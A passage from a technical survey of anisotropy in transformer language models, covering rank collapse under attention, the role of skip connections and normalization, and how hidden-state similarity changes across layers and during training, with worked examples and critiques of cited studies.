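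A strong common component does not require outliers. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity of 0.48 at GPT-2's embedding layer, before any attention. The largest coordinate contributed only 5.4% of it, and the top three contributed 16%, so deleting a few coordinates would leave most of the similarity. In GPT-2's final layer, by contrast, the top three contribute 97%.

Outliers in the hidden states could still influence how the output embeddings drift. The rare-token and Adam explanations both require hidden states that share a direction, and outlier dimensions provide one. In the models Macocco and colleagues studied, the output embeddings' values in these dimensions were often more closely related to token frequency than their values in other dimensions. But Adam rescales the update to each coordinate, so a huge value in one coordinate of the hidden state need not cause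 a huge shift in the same coordinate of the embeddings. This may be why the common component of the token embeddings can be spread over many coordinates while that of the hidden states is concentrated in one or two.

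## Does self-attention produce anisotropy by itself?

Self-attention strengthens a direction that hidden states already share, but it does not make every transformer anisotropic. An attention block averages vectors, which shrinks the differences between them and keeps what they have in common. Skip connections and normalization weaken this effect, and some trained transformers, including the large Pythia models, end with nearly isotropic vectors. Attention cannot be the only source of anisotropy, because GPT-2's vectors already have an average cosine similarity of 0.48 before the first attention block.

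### Models without a long tail of rare tokens

If rare tokens caused all anisotropy, models with few or no rare tokens should be nearly isotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* by measuring the average cosine similarity between hidden states in every layer of many models.

They first used WikiText-103 to test four language models that read characters or bytes. All were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. ByT5, MANTa-LM and one version of CANINE, which also predict characters or bytes, had even higher average cosines than the models that predict words or word pieces. This is good evidence that rare tokens are not the only cause. A byte vocabulary does still have a few unused entries, because 13 of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding.

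Speech models gave a similar result, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. Whisper is the weakest example because it outputs text and so has rare tokens of its own, but the other two learn from audio alone.

Among the image models, BEiT and DeiT were anisotropic in some layers, but ViT had a low average cosine throughout and MiT was isotropic. ViT and MiT both use self-attention, so they contradict the paper's title if it is read literally. Most of the convolutional networks were isotropic, but this is weak evidence that attention causes anisotropy. The isotropic networks included CvT, a hybrid that contains attention, and the only anisotropic one, ResNet-50, contains none. Ethayarajh also found anisotropy in ELMo, a recurrent model without self-attention.

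A common component can arise without attention. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If a wide layer with random weights and ReLU receives two vectors at right angles, its two outputs have a cosine of about 1/π, or 0.32, because none of their coordinates can be negative.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether the average cosine rises and falls across layers with the length of the mean hidden state. They found no significant correlation in GPT-2, HuBERT and several other models, and concluded that anisotropy does not always come from a drift in a shared direction. The test does not support this conclusion, because a high average cosine always implies a shared direction, and the length of the mean also depends on the lengths of the hidden states, which can change from layer to layer.

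### Averaging three vectors

An attention block usually has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the hidden state of token i by three learned matrices to get a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). It then computes:

- weight: a(i, j) = softmax of q(i) · k(j) / √d, taken over the tokens j
- output: o(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j)

Here d is the number of coordinates in a query. The weights for each token i are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

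Suppose a text has three tokens with the vectors (4, 0), (−1, 3) and (0, −3), and the values are the vectors themselves. Let the attention weights be:

| Output for | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second token | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Third token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first output is 0.5 (4, 0) + 0.25 (−1, 3) + 0.25 (0, −3) = (1.75, 0). The other two are (0.5, 0.75) and (0.75, −0.75). The mean of the three vectors is still (1, 0), but each vector is a quarter as far from it as before. A skip connection adds the output to the old vector instead of replacing the old vector with the output. The next table gives the average cosine when we apply the same weights repeatedly, with and without a skip connection.

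| Rounds of attention | Attention alone | With a skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0.96 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The skip connection slows the alignment but doesn't stop it. Each round with the skip connection doubles the mean but multiplies the differences from the mean by only 1.25. If the mean were zero, every vector would keep its direction and neither column would change, so averaging aligns the vectors only when they share a common component.

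### Rank collapse

Real attention weights are not fixed, and this makes pure attention collapse faster. Similar tokens have similar queries, so they attend to the same tokens in nearly the same proportions, and their outputs become more similar still. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, turned this into a bound. Let r be the size of what remains after subtracting the best single vector from every token in a text. For one attention layer with a single head and no skip connection:

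r(new) ≤ c · r³

The constant c depends on the size of the weight matrices. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.1, then r is at most 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two. As all tokens converge to the same vector, the matrix of hidden states approaches rank 1, which researchers call rank collapse. Convergence is guaranteed only when the weights and the differences between tokens are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed collapse well beyond that range. When they removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, tokens rapidly became identical with depth, both before and after training.

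They argued that real transformers avoid collapse mainly because of skip connections, which let part of each token's vector bypass any number of attention blocks. Their proof is weak on this point, since it shows only that some choices of weights preserve the differences between tokens. *Force without transmission* (2026) provides more direct evidence that skip connections matter, since weakening them in small transformers was enough to collapse the representations onto a single direction.

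Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that ordinary skip connections are not enough in a very deep untrained model. They assumed that attention weights are equal and that the feed-forward blocks are linear. Each attention block then adds the same vector to every token in a text. If the n tokens start at right angles and have equal lengths, their formulas simplify to the following average cosine after L layers:

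average cosine = (s^L − 1) / (n + s^L − 1), where s = 1 + α²

The model multiplies a block's output by α before adding it to the residual stream. With the usual α of 1 and 512 tokens, the average cosine is 0.50 after nine layers and 0.89 after twelve. If α is 1/√L, the average cosine is about 0.003 after twelve layers.

Collapse at initialization also makes a model hard to train. Noci and colleagues calculated that the squared length of the gradient for the query weights is proportional to (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the correlation between tokens. When ρ is 0.9, the squared length is a hundredth of what it is when ρ is 0. A model that starts close to collapse therefore learns useful attention patterns slowly.

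Rank collapse concerns tokens within one text, whereas researchers usually measure anisotropy in trained models by averaging cosines over pairs of tokens drawn from many texts. The tokens of each text could become identical while different texts pointed in unrelated directions. In the equal-weights calculation, tokens from different texts stay at right angles if the embeddings have no common component. But attention can greatly amplify a small common component. If the embeddings start with an average cosine of 0.05, the same calculation gives an average cosine of about 0.96 between tokens from different texts after twelve layers.

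### What counteracts the averaging

A trained transformer has several other parts that limit the collapse:

- Feed-forward blocks can enlarge small differences between tokens, and Dong and colleagues proved that this slows the collapse in their bound. They did not see such a benefit when they removed skip connections from trained models, but those feed-forward blocks were then receiving inputs unlike any they had seen in training.
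- Scaling and dropout help at initialization. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) finds that dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, keeps the correlation between tokens below 1. Scaling down the output of each block has the same effect.
- Attention masks matter if they restrict each token to a small neighbourhood. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that local or sparse masks slow the collapse.

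The effect of layer normalization is disputed. Dong and colleagues claimed that it plays no role, because they could absorb it into the weight matrices. Wu and colleagues refuted this. They found that attention can behave in much more varied ways with layer normalization than without it, although it still collapses for certain kinds of value matrices.

The position of normalization also matters. Noci and colleagues found that token similarity grows more slowly when the model normalizes the input of each block, as most current models do. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) examines the older design, which normalizes after each residual addition. In that design, attention raises token similarity at initialization, and RMSNorm then shrinks the gradient that reaches earlier layers, which makes the collapse harder to undo during training.

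The speed of averaging depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the attention matrix. In the example with three tokens, these are 1 and 0.25, so each round leaves a quarter of the differences. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that this gap causes untrained attention to collapse as the context grows longer, and proposes removing the dominant direction from the attention matrix.

Collapse in trained models is only partial. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) measured token similarity in GPT-2 Medium and image transformers and found large groups of tokens with a cosine similarity of about 1 to each other, while other tokens remained distinct.

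### Shifting the input of an untrained block

Godey and colleagues tested how a single untrained block responds when its input embeddings share a common component. They fed 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings into a block with BERT's initial weights, adding the same random vector b to every embedding. They repeated this while increasing the norm of b.

The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the inputs at every length of b, as the averaging account predicts. At one length of b, the input and output vectors were about equally long, and this length was close to that of hidden states in a trained BERT. Godey and colleagues suggested that BERT's representations settle near this point. A simpler explanation is probably the layer normalization at the end of each BERT block, which before training gives every output a length of √768, or about 27.7, whatever the input.

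The shift also made attention sharper, meaning that each token put more weight on a few others. As b grew longer, the largest attention weights rose and the smallest fell, although the effect was weak for small shifts. Godey and colleagues therefore proposed a second link between attention and anisotropy, in which training may favour sharp attention and a shared direction may be a way to achieve it.

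### What a shared direction does to attention

Their explanation is that a shared direction in the queries and keys makes the dot products between them larger. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a large score that every key receives has no effect. Writing each query and key as a mean plus a deviation, q = q̄ + δq and k = k̄ + δk, splits the score into four parts:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

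For a given query, the first two parts are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax and the mean key k̄ does not affect the attention weights. The mean query affects them through q̄ · δk. This part is the same for every query, so a long mean query makes all tokens attend more to the same keys.

For example, with a query of (2, 0), the keys (−5, 1) and (−6, 0) have scores of −10 and −12. Without the division by √d, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding (−100, 0) to both keys changes the scores to −210 and −212 but does not change the weights. Doubling the query to (4, 0) raises the larger weight to 0.98.

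A common component in the hidden states can thus sharpen attention by lengthening the mean query. But the learned constant that BERT adds to every query could provide the same mean query even if the hidden states were centered, and larger query weights would sharpen attention without any shift.

### Queries and keys during training

To see whether such a shift develops in practice, Godey and colleagues used 128 text samples to compare the mean query and mean key in each attention head across the training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of retrained copies of BERT. Two random directions in a head's 64 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.125 of zero. But in almost all heads, the two means became aligned during training, pointing in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones.

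In one head, the two means began moving in the same direction within the first few checkpoints, while in another they began moving apart only after 8% of training. The dot product of the means grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper in every layer. Copies trained from other random seeds followed similar trends.

This is a correlation, as Godey and colleagues acknowledge. They did not show that sharp attention requires anisotropic queries and keys, or which of the two develops first. The growing dot product of the means cannot itself cause the sharper attention, because that part of the score cancels in the softmax.

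Later measurements support a narrower role for the mean query. In *Q-Filters*, Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) found that the queries in each tested head of Llama 3.1 8B share one direction, and that the keys usually lie on the opposite side of the origin. A key's position along this direction predicted how much attention its token received on average. They used this position to discard unimportant tokens from a model's memory without computing any attention weights. The direction was nearly the same for different collections of text, so it is a property of the model rather than of a particular input.

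Queries and keys are not opposed in every model. In *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) calculated the cosine between the mean query and the mean key in three current models, leaving out the first token of each text.

| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.72 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.66 |
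| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

Qwen3 works well even though its mean query and mean key are almost at right angles, so a capable model does not need them to align. Its queries and keys may each still be anisotropic, because each set can lie in a narrow cone even if the two cones point in unrelated directions.

Hidden states and keys can also differ in anisotropy within one model. In *Regularize or Localize* (2026), models trained with a penalty on hidden-state anisotropy still had keys with an average cosine similarity of about 0.76. Further training with a penalty on the keys and values cut the anisotropy of both by about 94%, while the same amount of training without that penalty cut it by only 4% to 5%. The direct penalty also raised perplexity by about 10%. Keys therefore tend strongly to be anisotropic, but training can largely remove this anisotropy, at least if some increase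 in perplexity is acceptable.

### The isotropic Pythia models

In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) challenged the general claim that self-attention produces anisotropy by itself. They were responding to *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), an earlier and more cautious version of the paper by Godey and colleagues, which concluded that anisotropy "may be an inherent property of the self-attention mechanism". Machina and Mercer found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. These models are standard transformers with self-attention, trained to predict the next token, so neither attention nor the usual training objective guarantees anisotropy.

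Machina and Mercer then used Pythia's public checkpoints to follow how the smaller and larger models diverged. They concluded that anisotropy did not develop the way earlier theories predicted, and that training had adjusted the large models' final layer normalization so that the output became isotropic.

The learned scale g(k) and offset b(k) of layer normalization can each remove a common component that all the earlier layers have carried. Suppose one coordinate is always 16 in 768-dimensional vectors after standardization. It accounts for 256 of each vector's squared length of 768, so the average cosine between vectors is at least about 0.33. An offset of −16 g(k) cancels that coordinate, and a scale near zero makes it negligible.

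The two papers differ in which layers they examine. Kulkarni and colleagues list Machina and Mercer's paper among studies of last-layer representations. Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine in every layer and counted a model as anisotropic if at least one layer had a high value. A model that removes the common component in its final normalization can therefore be isotropic in its last layer and still count as anisotropic under Godey and colleagues' criterion. A separate study of saturation by Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot is consistent with Machina and Mercer's last-layer result, since it found low average cosine in the last layer of the larger Pythia models.

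The measurements are therefore compatible, although the two titles contradict each other. If "inherent" means that every transformer must have anisotropic representations, Machina and Mercer are right, and the isotropic MiT model in the paper they dispute supports their view. Their counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that attention tends to strengthen a shared direction inside the network, because a model with an isotropic final layer can still be anisotropic in earlier layers.

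It is less clear why the smaller Pythia models did not make the same correction. Machina and Mercer compare models of different sizes, so their results cannot show that size alone is responsible. Batch size and weight decay, which affect the output matrix, could also influence the final normalization.

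## How does anisotropy change from layer to layer?

How anisotropy changes across layers depends on the model and the measure. In GPT-2, the average cosine between hidden states rises towards the last layer, but the share of variance along the strongest direction is highest in the middle layers. Much of this difference probably comes from a few extremely long vectors, usually those of first tokens, which can account for most of the variance but hardly affect the average cosine.

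### Average cosine in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

Ethayarajh made the first layer-by-layer comparison, using sentences from a series of sentence-similarity tasks and only words that occurred in at least five different contexts. For every layer, Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences at random and averaged the cosines between occurrences from different contexts.

In the 12-layer GPT-2, the average cosine was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose more and more steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also became more anisotropic with depth, with exceptions. For example, BERT's average cosine was much higher in its second-to-last layer than in its last. The only isotropic layer was ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters and ignores context.

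Timkey and van Schijndel later found a similar jump at the end of GPT-2, from 0.64 in layer 11 to 0.89 in layer 12. The rise therefore does not depend on one set of sentences, although its size differs between the two studies.

### Subtracting a baseline

Ethayarajh used these averages to correct a second measurement, which was how much a word's vector changes with its context. The correction is a subtraction, made separately for each layer:

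adjusted self-similarity = (average cosine between uses of one word) − (average cosine between random words)

The adjusted score fell with depth in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer it was close to zero, and Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors there are almost maximally specific to their context.

Subtracting the baseline makes this result nearly inevitable. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the adjusted score cannot exceed 0.01, even for a word whose vector never changes. Two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.995 would score only 0.005, even though their cosine is halfway between the average for random words and the value for identical vectors. Dividing the score by its maximum, 1 minus the baseline, would give 0.5 and make layers easier to compare.

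Another of Ethayarajh's comparisons has a similar flaw. It measured the cosine between each word in a sentence and the sentence's mean vector, then subtracted the same baseline. But a word is closer to the mean of its sentence than to another single word, partly because the mean includes the word itself. For n vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of A, the average cosine with their mean is:

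√(A + (1 − A)/n)

If A is 0.4 and the sentence has 12 words, this is 0.67, so the adjusted score would be 0.27 even if the words were no more alike than random ones. Ethayarajh found adjusted scores above 0.20 in all but one layer of BERT and ELMo, and took them as a sign that words in the same sentence are more similar than random words. The formula could account for much of those scores.

In most layers of GPT-2, the adjusted score was close to zero, which is lower than the formula predicts. The first token may be the cause, because its vector is so long in the middle layers that it probably dominates the sentence mean. The other words would then be compared mostly with that token.

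### A peak in the middle layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, used a different measure and found a different pattern across layers. They centered each layer's hidden states and calculated the share of variance along the first singular direction. They used text from Wikipedia and averaged the result over batches of at least 4,096 vectors.

They compared two kinds of transformer. Encoders such as BERT let every token attend to the whole text, while decoders such as GPT-2 let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The decoders (GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon-7B, Llama 2 and OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters) all had a bell-shaped profile, with the highest share in the middle layers. The encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) had flatter profiles.

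Both studies include GPT-2, so the choice of models cannot fully explain why anisotropy peaks at the end in one study and in the middle in the other. Two differences between the measures probably matter more.

One is centering. Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the mean first, so the strong common component of GPT-2's last layer could not raise their score.

The other is vector length. Cosine ignores it, but the share of variance weights each vector by its squared length. Suppose ordinary hidden states have a length of 20 and those of first tokens a length of 3,000, which is roughly the scale in Llama 2 7B. If one vector in 2,000 belongs to a first token, the contributions to the mean squared length are:

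- first tokens: 3,000² / 2,000 = 4,500
- all other tokens: about 20² = 400

First tokens point in nearly the same direction in every text, so that direction accounts for about 4,500/4,900, or 92%, of the total. Centering barely changes this share, because the first tokens move the overall mean by only 3,000/2,000 = 1.5. Such rare tokens have little effect on the average cosine.

This would produce a bell shape, because the massive activations that make these vectors so long appear in early layers and disappear near the end.

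It could also explain the encoders' flatter profiles. Because BERT and RoBERTa normalize at the end of every layer, a single long vector cannot dominate the variance. The contrast that Razzhigaev and colleagues found may therefore depend more on where normalization occurs than on the direction of attention. Recalculating the profiles without first tokens would test this.

### Why one token can make a layer nearly rank one

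*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the first token matters this much. The paper studies two patterns in the middle layers of decoders. An attention sink is a token with little meaning, usually the first, that receives a large part of the attention. A compression valley is a run of layers in which the matrix of hidden states for a text is close to rank one.

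They prove that a sufficiently long first vector must cause the second pattern. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector x(0), and let R be the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then:

σ(1)² ≥ M + αR

Here α is the average squared cosine between the other vectors and x(0), weighted by their squared lengths. The proof takes one step. The total squared length along the direction of x(0) is exactly M + αR, and σ(1)² is the largest such total for any direction. Dividing by M + R gives a lower bound on the first direction's share:

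share ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

In a text with one vector of length 3,000 and 1,000 vectors of length 20, M is 9,000,000, R is 400,000 and c is 22.5. Even if α is zero, so that every other vector is at right angles to the long one, the share is at least 95.7%. The whole matrix is almost rank one, although the ordinary tokens may point in many different directions.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma, on about 7,500 mathematics problems. When the first token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, usually within the first six layers, the entropy of the squared singular values dropped and attention sinks appeared. The layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, these changes happened at layer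 5 whatever the input.

They also removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, which kept that token's vector to at most twice the length of the others. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In models where the long vector develops in several stages, such as Qwen2 7B, removing one stage reduced the compression and removing all of them eliminated it.

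It is harder to tell how concentrated the vectors remained after the intervention, because the paper labels the entropy both as normalized and as a number of bits. If the value of 0.5 is in bits, it corresponds to only about 1.4 directions, so the hidden states would still have been highly concentrated. If it is normalized, it is half of the maximum entropy, which would correspond to about 12 directions in a text of 150 tokens.

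From these results, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that decoders work in three phases. In their account, the first fifth of the layers mixes information between tokens, the layers up to about 85% of the depth compress it, and the remaining layers refine the prediction. The experiments support the timing, but the low rank does not show that the model is compressing the text's content, because the dominant direction comes from the first token, whose vector is nearly the same in every text. Leaving that token out of the matrix would help to show whether ordinary tokens also lose dimensions in these layers.

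### High cosines with many or few directions

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, show how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. Using the same set of sentences in ten languages, they computed the average cosine over 5,000 random pairs of hidden states and counted the principal axes needed to capture 98% of the variance. The table gives the count for the layer where they find that the languages share their representations most.

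| Model | Average cosine | Axes for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine, but OPT's variance is spread over most of its 4,096 dimensions, while Qwen3's lies almost entirely along two. OPT's hidden states therefore look like a cloud shifted away from the origin that varies in many directions. Qwen3's hidden states also have a strong common component, but they vary mostly along one or two directions, as they would if a few vectors were very long.

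The count of axes also has a limitation, because it can be high even when one axis holds most of the variance. OPT could need 3,477 axes even if the first held as much as 87% of the variance, provided that the remaining variance was spread evenly over the other axes. Its high count is therefore compatible with the bell-shaped profile that Razzhigaev and colleagues found in the OPT family.

A small share of the variance can also carry important information. When Holmström and colleagues removed the two strongest axes from Qwen3-8B, the remaining vectors were much more isotropic and held most of the information about which language a sentence was in. A measure that keeps only the dominant directions would exclude this information.

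### Small and large models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, again used the average cosine and asked whether its change from layer to layer depends on model size. They call it embedding condensation when cosines concentrate near 1 as tokens pass through the layers. Unlike Ethayarajh, they compared tokens within the same text, using 100 passages from WikiText-103.

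In the smallest GPT-2, nearly all cosines approached 1 in the deeper layers. Qwen3-0.6B showed the same tendency more weakly. In the largest GPT-2 and in Qwen3-32B, the cosines stayed moderate or declined gradually after an early rise. Liu and colleagues found the same ordering by size in the Qwen1, Qwen2.5 and BLOOM families, and when the input was medical texts, film reviews and encyclopedia passages.

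Liu and colleagues' main statistic is the rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average cosine. It measures how consistently the cosine rises with depth, not how high it is. A model whose average cosine rose with every layer, from 0.10 to 0.12, would score 1, while one that fluctuated randomly around 0.99 would score about 0. They also checked the average cosine in the last few layers, where the effect of size was in the same direction but weaker.

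This distinction may reconcile the paper's BLOOM result with the table above, where the larger BLOOM model has the higher average cosine. Cosines can rise less steadily with depth in a large model and still be higher overall. The paper's phrase "Larger model, less condensation" is therefore safest to read as describing the trend across layers.

Models of different sizes usually differ in depth and hidden-state width, so Liu and colleagues trained four GPT-2-style models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward blocks. The larger models again showed less condensation, so the effect does not require a wider hidden state or more layers. But training lasted only about 1,900 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, so most weights were probably still close to their initial values. The result may apply more to untrained models than to fully trained ones.

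Condensation exists before training. In OLMo 3 7B, the average cosine rose with depth most consistently at initialization, as the calculations on repeated averaging by attention predict. In the finished model, it tended to fall with depth. If the average cosine rises with depth in a small trained model, the rise may therefore be partly left over from initialization.

Training a small model to imitate a large one's outputs also does not give it the large model's profile. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and found similar profiles in both. A plausible reason is that this training constrains the model's predictions but still allows many arrangements of its hidden states.

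### Llama with attention in both directions

BERT had lower average cosines than GPT-2 in Ethayarajh's study, so attention in both directions might reduce anisotropy. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* on Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a reduced version of Llama 2. They used existing variants that had learned, by filling in masked words, to attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

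The average cosine increased in every layer, contrary to the researchers' expectation. (The paper's conclusion states that isotropy increased, which contradicts its own results.) The difference between BERT and GPT-2 therefore may not come from the direction of attention. However, the comparison is confounded because the modified model was also trained further on a different task.

Two more variants had further training with a contrastive method, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes others apart. The unsupervised variant, which needs no labelled pairs, had the lowest average cosines, and the supervised variant had the highest. In all the Llama variants, the average cosine jumped in the second layer and then fell. It rose again towards the end in all except the unsupervised variant, where it declined in the later layers. The average cosine in the later layers can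 therefore rise or fall in the same architecture, depending on how the model was trained.

### The states of a Mamba model

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that has no attention. Each layer keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it token by token. Papers may use "state" to mean either this recurrent memory or the usual hidden state vector that passes from layer to layer.

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, measured the recurrent memory of a 130-million-parameter Mamba after it had read a whole sentence. The average cosine between sentences was 0.9999, or an angle of about 0.8 degrees. For a sentence about a cat and another about quantum physics, the first numbers in the two vectors differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

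Wagh and Singh describe this as a collapse and report that a classifier trained on these vectors put all 1,043 sentences of a grammar test into one class. But a classifier using the same kind of vector recognised the sentiment of film reviews with 79% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, so the small differences between the vectors must contain usable information. A large common component can bring the average cosine extremely close to 1 without removing the differences between sentences.

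The figures for the model's outputs are less consistent. Wagh and Singh averaged the output vectors over each sentence and got an average cosine of 0.453 for ten unrelated sentences and 0.9966 for 1,500 pairs from a similarity test. Many of those pairs have related meanings, which should raise the average, but probably not by this much. They do not explain the gap.

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) tracks anisotropy across layers, which neither figure does. It measures the hidden states passed between layers, the closest equivalent to a transformer's hidden states. Two Mamba models were more isotropic than the transformers Pythia and Falcon by effective rank and IsoScore. In Jamba2, which combines both designs, the attention blocks increased the dominance of the first principal axis, and the Mamba layers after them gradually reduced it. This fits the idea that attention strengthens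 a dominant direction, though these measures could also reflect a few very long vectors.

### Where the profiles agree

Most of the trained transformer language models in these studies, old and new, have high average cosines in their middle layers. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) examines three models of computer code and reports that the lowest average cosine in any layer was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder, so none of their layers comes near isotropy. By contrast, only measures that weight vectors by length support the bell-shaped profile.

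The models differ most in their last layers. The average cosine approaches 1 in the smallest GPT-2, drops after the second-to-last layer in BERT, and is low in the large Pythia models that Machina and Mercer studied. One reason may be the final normalization. For GPT-2 and Llama, the widely used Hugging Face software applies this normalization to the last hidden states it returns, but not to those from earlier layers. A sudden change at the last layer may therefore come from the normalization rather than from that layer's attention or feed-forward block. Measuring the last layer's output before and after normalization would separate the two effects.

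## How does anisotropy change during training?

How anisotropy changes during training depends on the measure and the stage of training. In the hidden states of decoders, the share of variance along the strongest direction grows and then levels off. Intrinsic dimension rises early and falls later, while effective rank falls, rises and falls again. The measures are most consistent late in pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text), when the hidden states of most decoders come to use fewer directions. Fine-tuning can then raise or lower anisotropy, depending on the task and the measure.

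### Variance and intrinsic dimension

Razzhigaev and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer measurements at successive checkpoints of two decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B. In both models, the share of variance along the first singular direction grew during training and then levelled off.

They also estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data varies locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although it takes up three-dimensional space. The estimate needs only the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbour, r(1), and to its second nearest, r(2). If the vectors lie evenly on a d-dimensional surface, at least locally, then for any number q above 1:

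share of vectors with r(2)/r(1) > q = q^(−d)

Half of the ratios exceed 2 if d is 1, 1.41 if d is 2, and 1.014 if d is 50. The ratios get closer to 1 as d grows because near neighbours in many dimensions lie at almost the same distance. Plotting the logarithm of the fraction of ratios above a value against the logarithm of that value gives a straight line with slope −d.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply early in training and declined later in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7 billion parameters, in Pythia-2.8B and in TinyLlama-1.1B. The rise and decline did not correlate with the warm-up, when the learning rate climbs to its maximum. Warm-up took up only about 0.1% of the training tokens for BLOOM and TinyLlama and 1% for Pythia.

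A common component has no effect on intrinsic dimension, because adding the same vector to every hidden state doesn't change the distances between them. A few extremely long vectors can dominate the share of variance but hardly affect intrinsic dimension, since each vector counts once.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give values for the later part of the curve. They measured feed-forward activations on Wikipedia text in two decoders, Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-360M, and one encoder, EuroBERT-210M. They first approximated the activations as mixtures of a limited number of learned directions, so the values do not describe complete hidden states. The table compares the first and last groups of checkpoints.

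| Model | Training steps | Layer | Intrinsic dimension | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 10,000–22,000, then 126,000–138,000 | First | 52 → 45 | 142 → 128 |
| | | Middle | 76 → 68 | 261 → 204 |
| | | Last | 16 → 12 | 4.4 → 2.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 160,000–640,000, then 2.08–2.56 million | First | 47 → 44 | 119 → 88 |
| | | Middle | 73 → 64 | 235 → 214 |
| | | Last | 30 → 15 | 31 → 1.9 |
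| EuroBERT-210M | 10,000–60,000, then 430,000–480,000 | First | 55 → 68 | 167 → 197 |
| | | Middle | 52 → 34 | 164 → 7.2 |
| | | Last | 61 → 45 | 211 → 119 |

Both measures fell in every decoder layer in the table. The encoder layers were less consistent. The first layer came to use more dimensions, while the middle layer's intrinsic dimension fell to 24 by about step 150,000 and then recovered to 34.

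### Massive activations grow throughout training

Massive activations could explain why the share of variance grows and then levels off. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked these activations in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran ten text passages through each model at dozens of checkpoints and divided the largest value in each layer's hidden states by the median.

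The untrained models had no massive activations. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion version and 3,200 in the 12-billion version. (The smallest model's values are too low to count as massive under the usual definition, but they stand out from the rest in the same way.)

In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, the ratio peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps and was still rising when training ended at step 143,000. This pattern was clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

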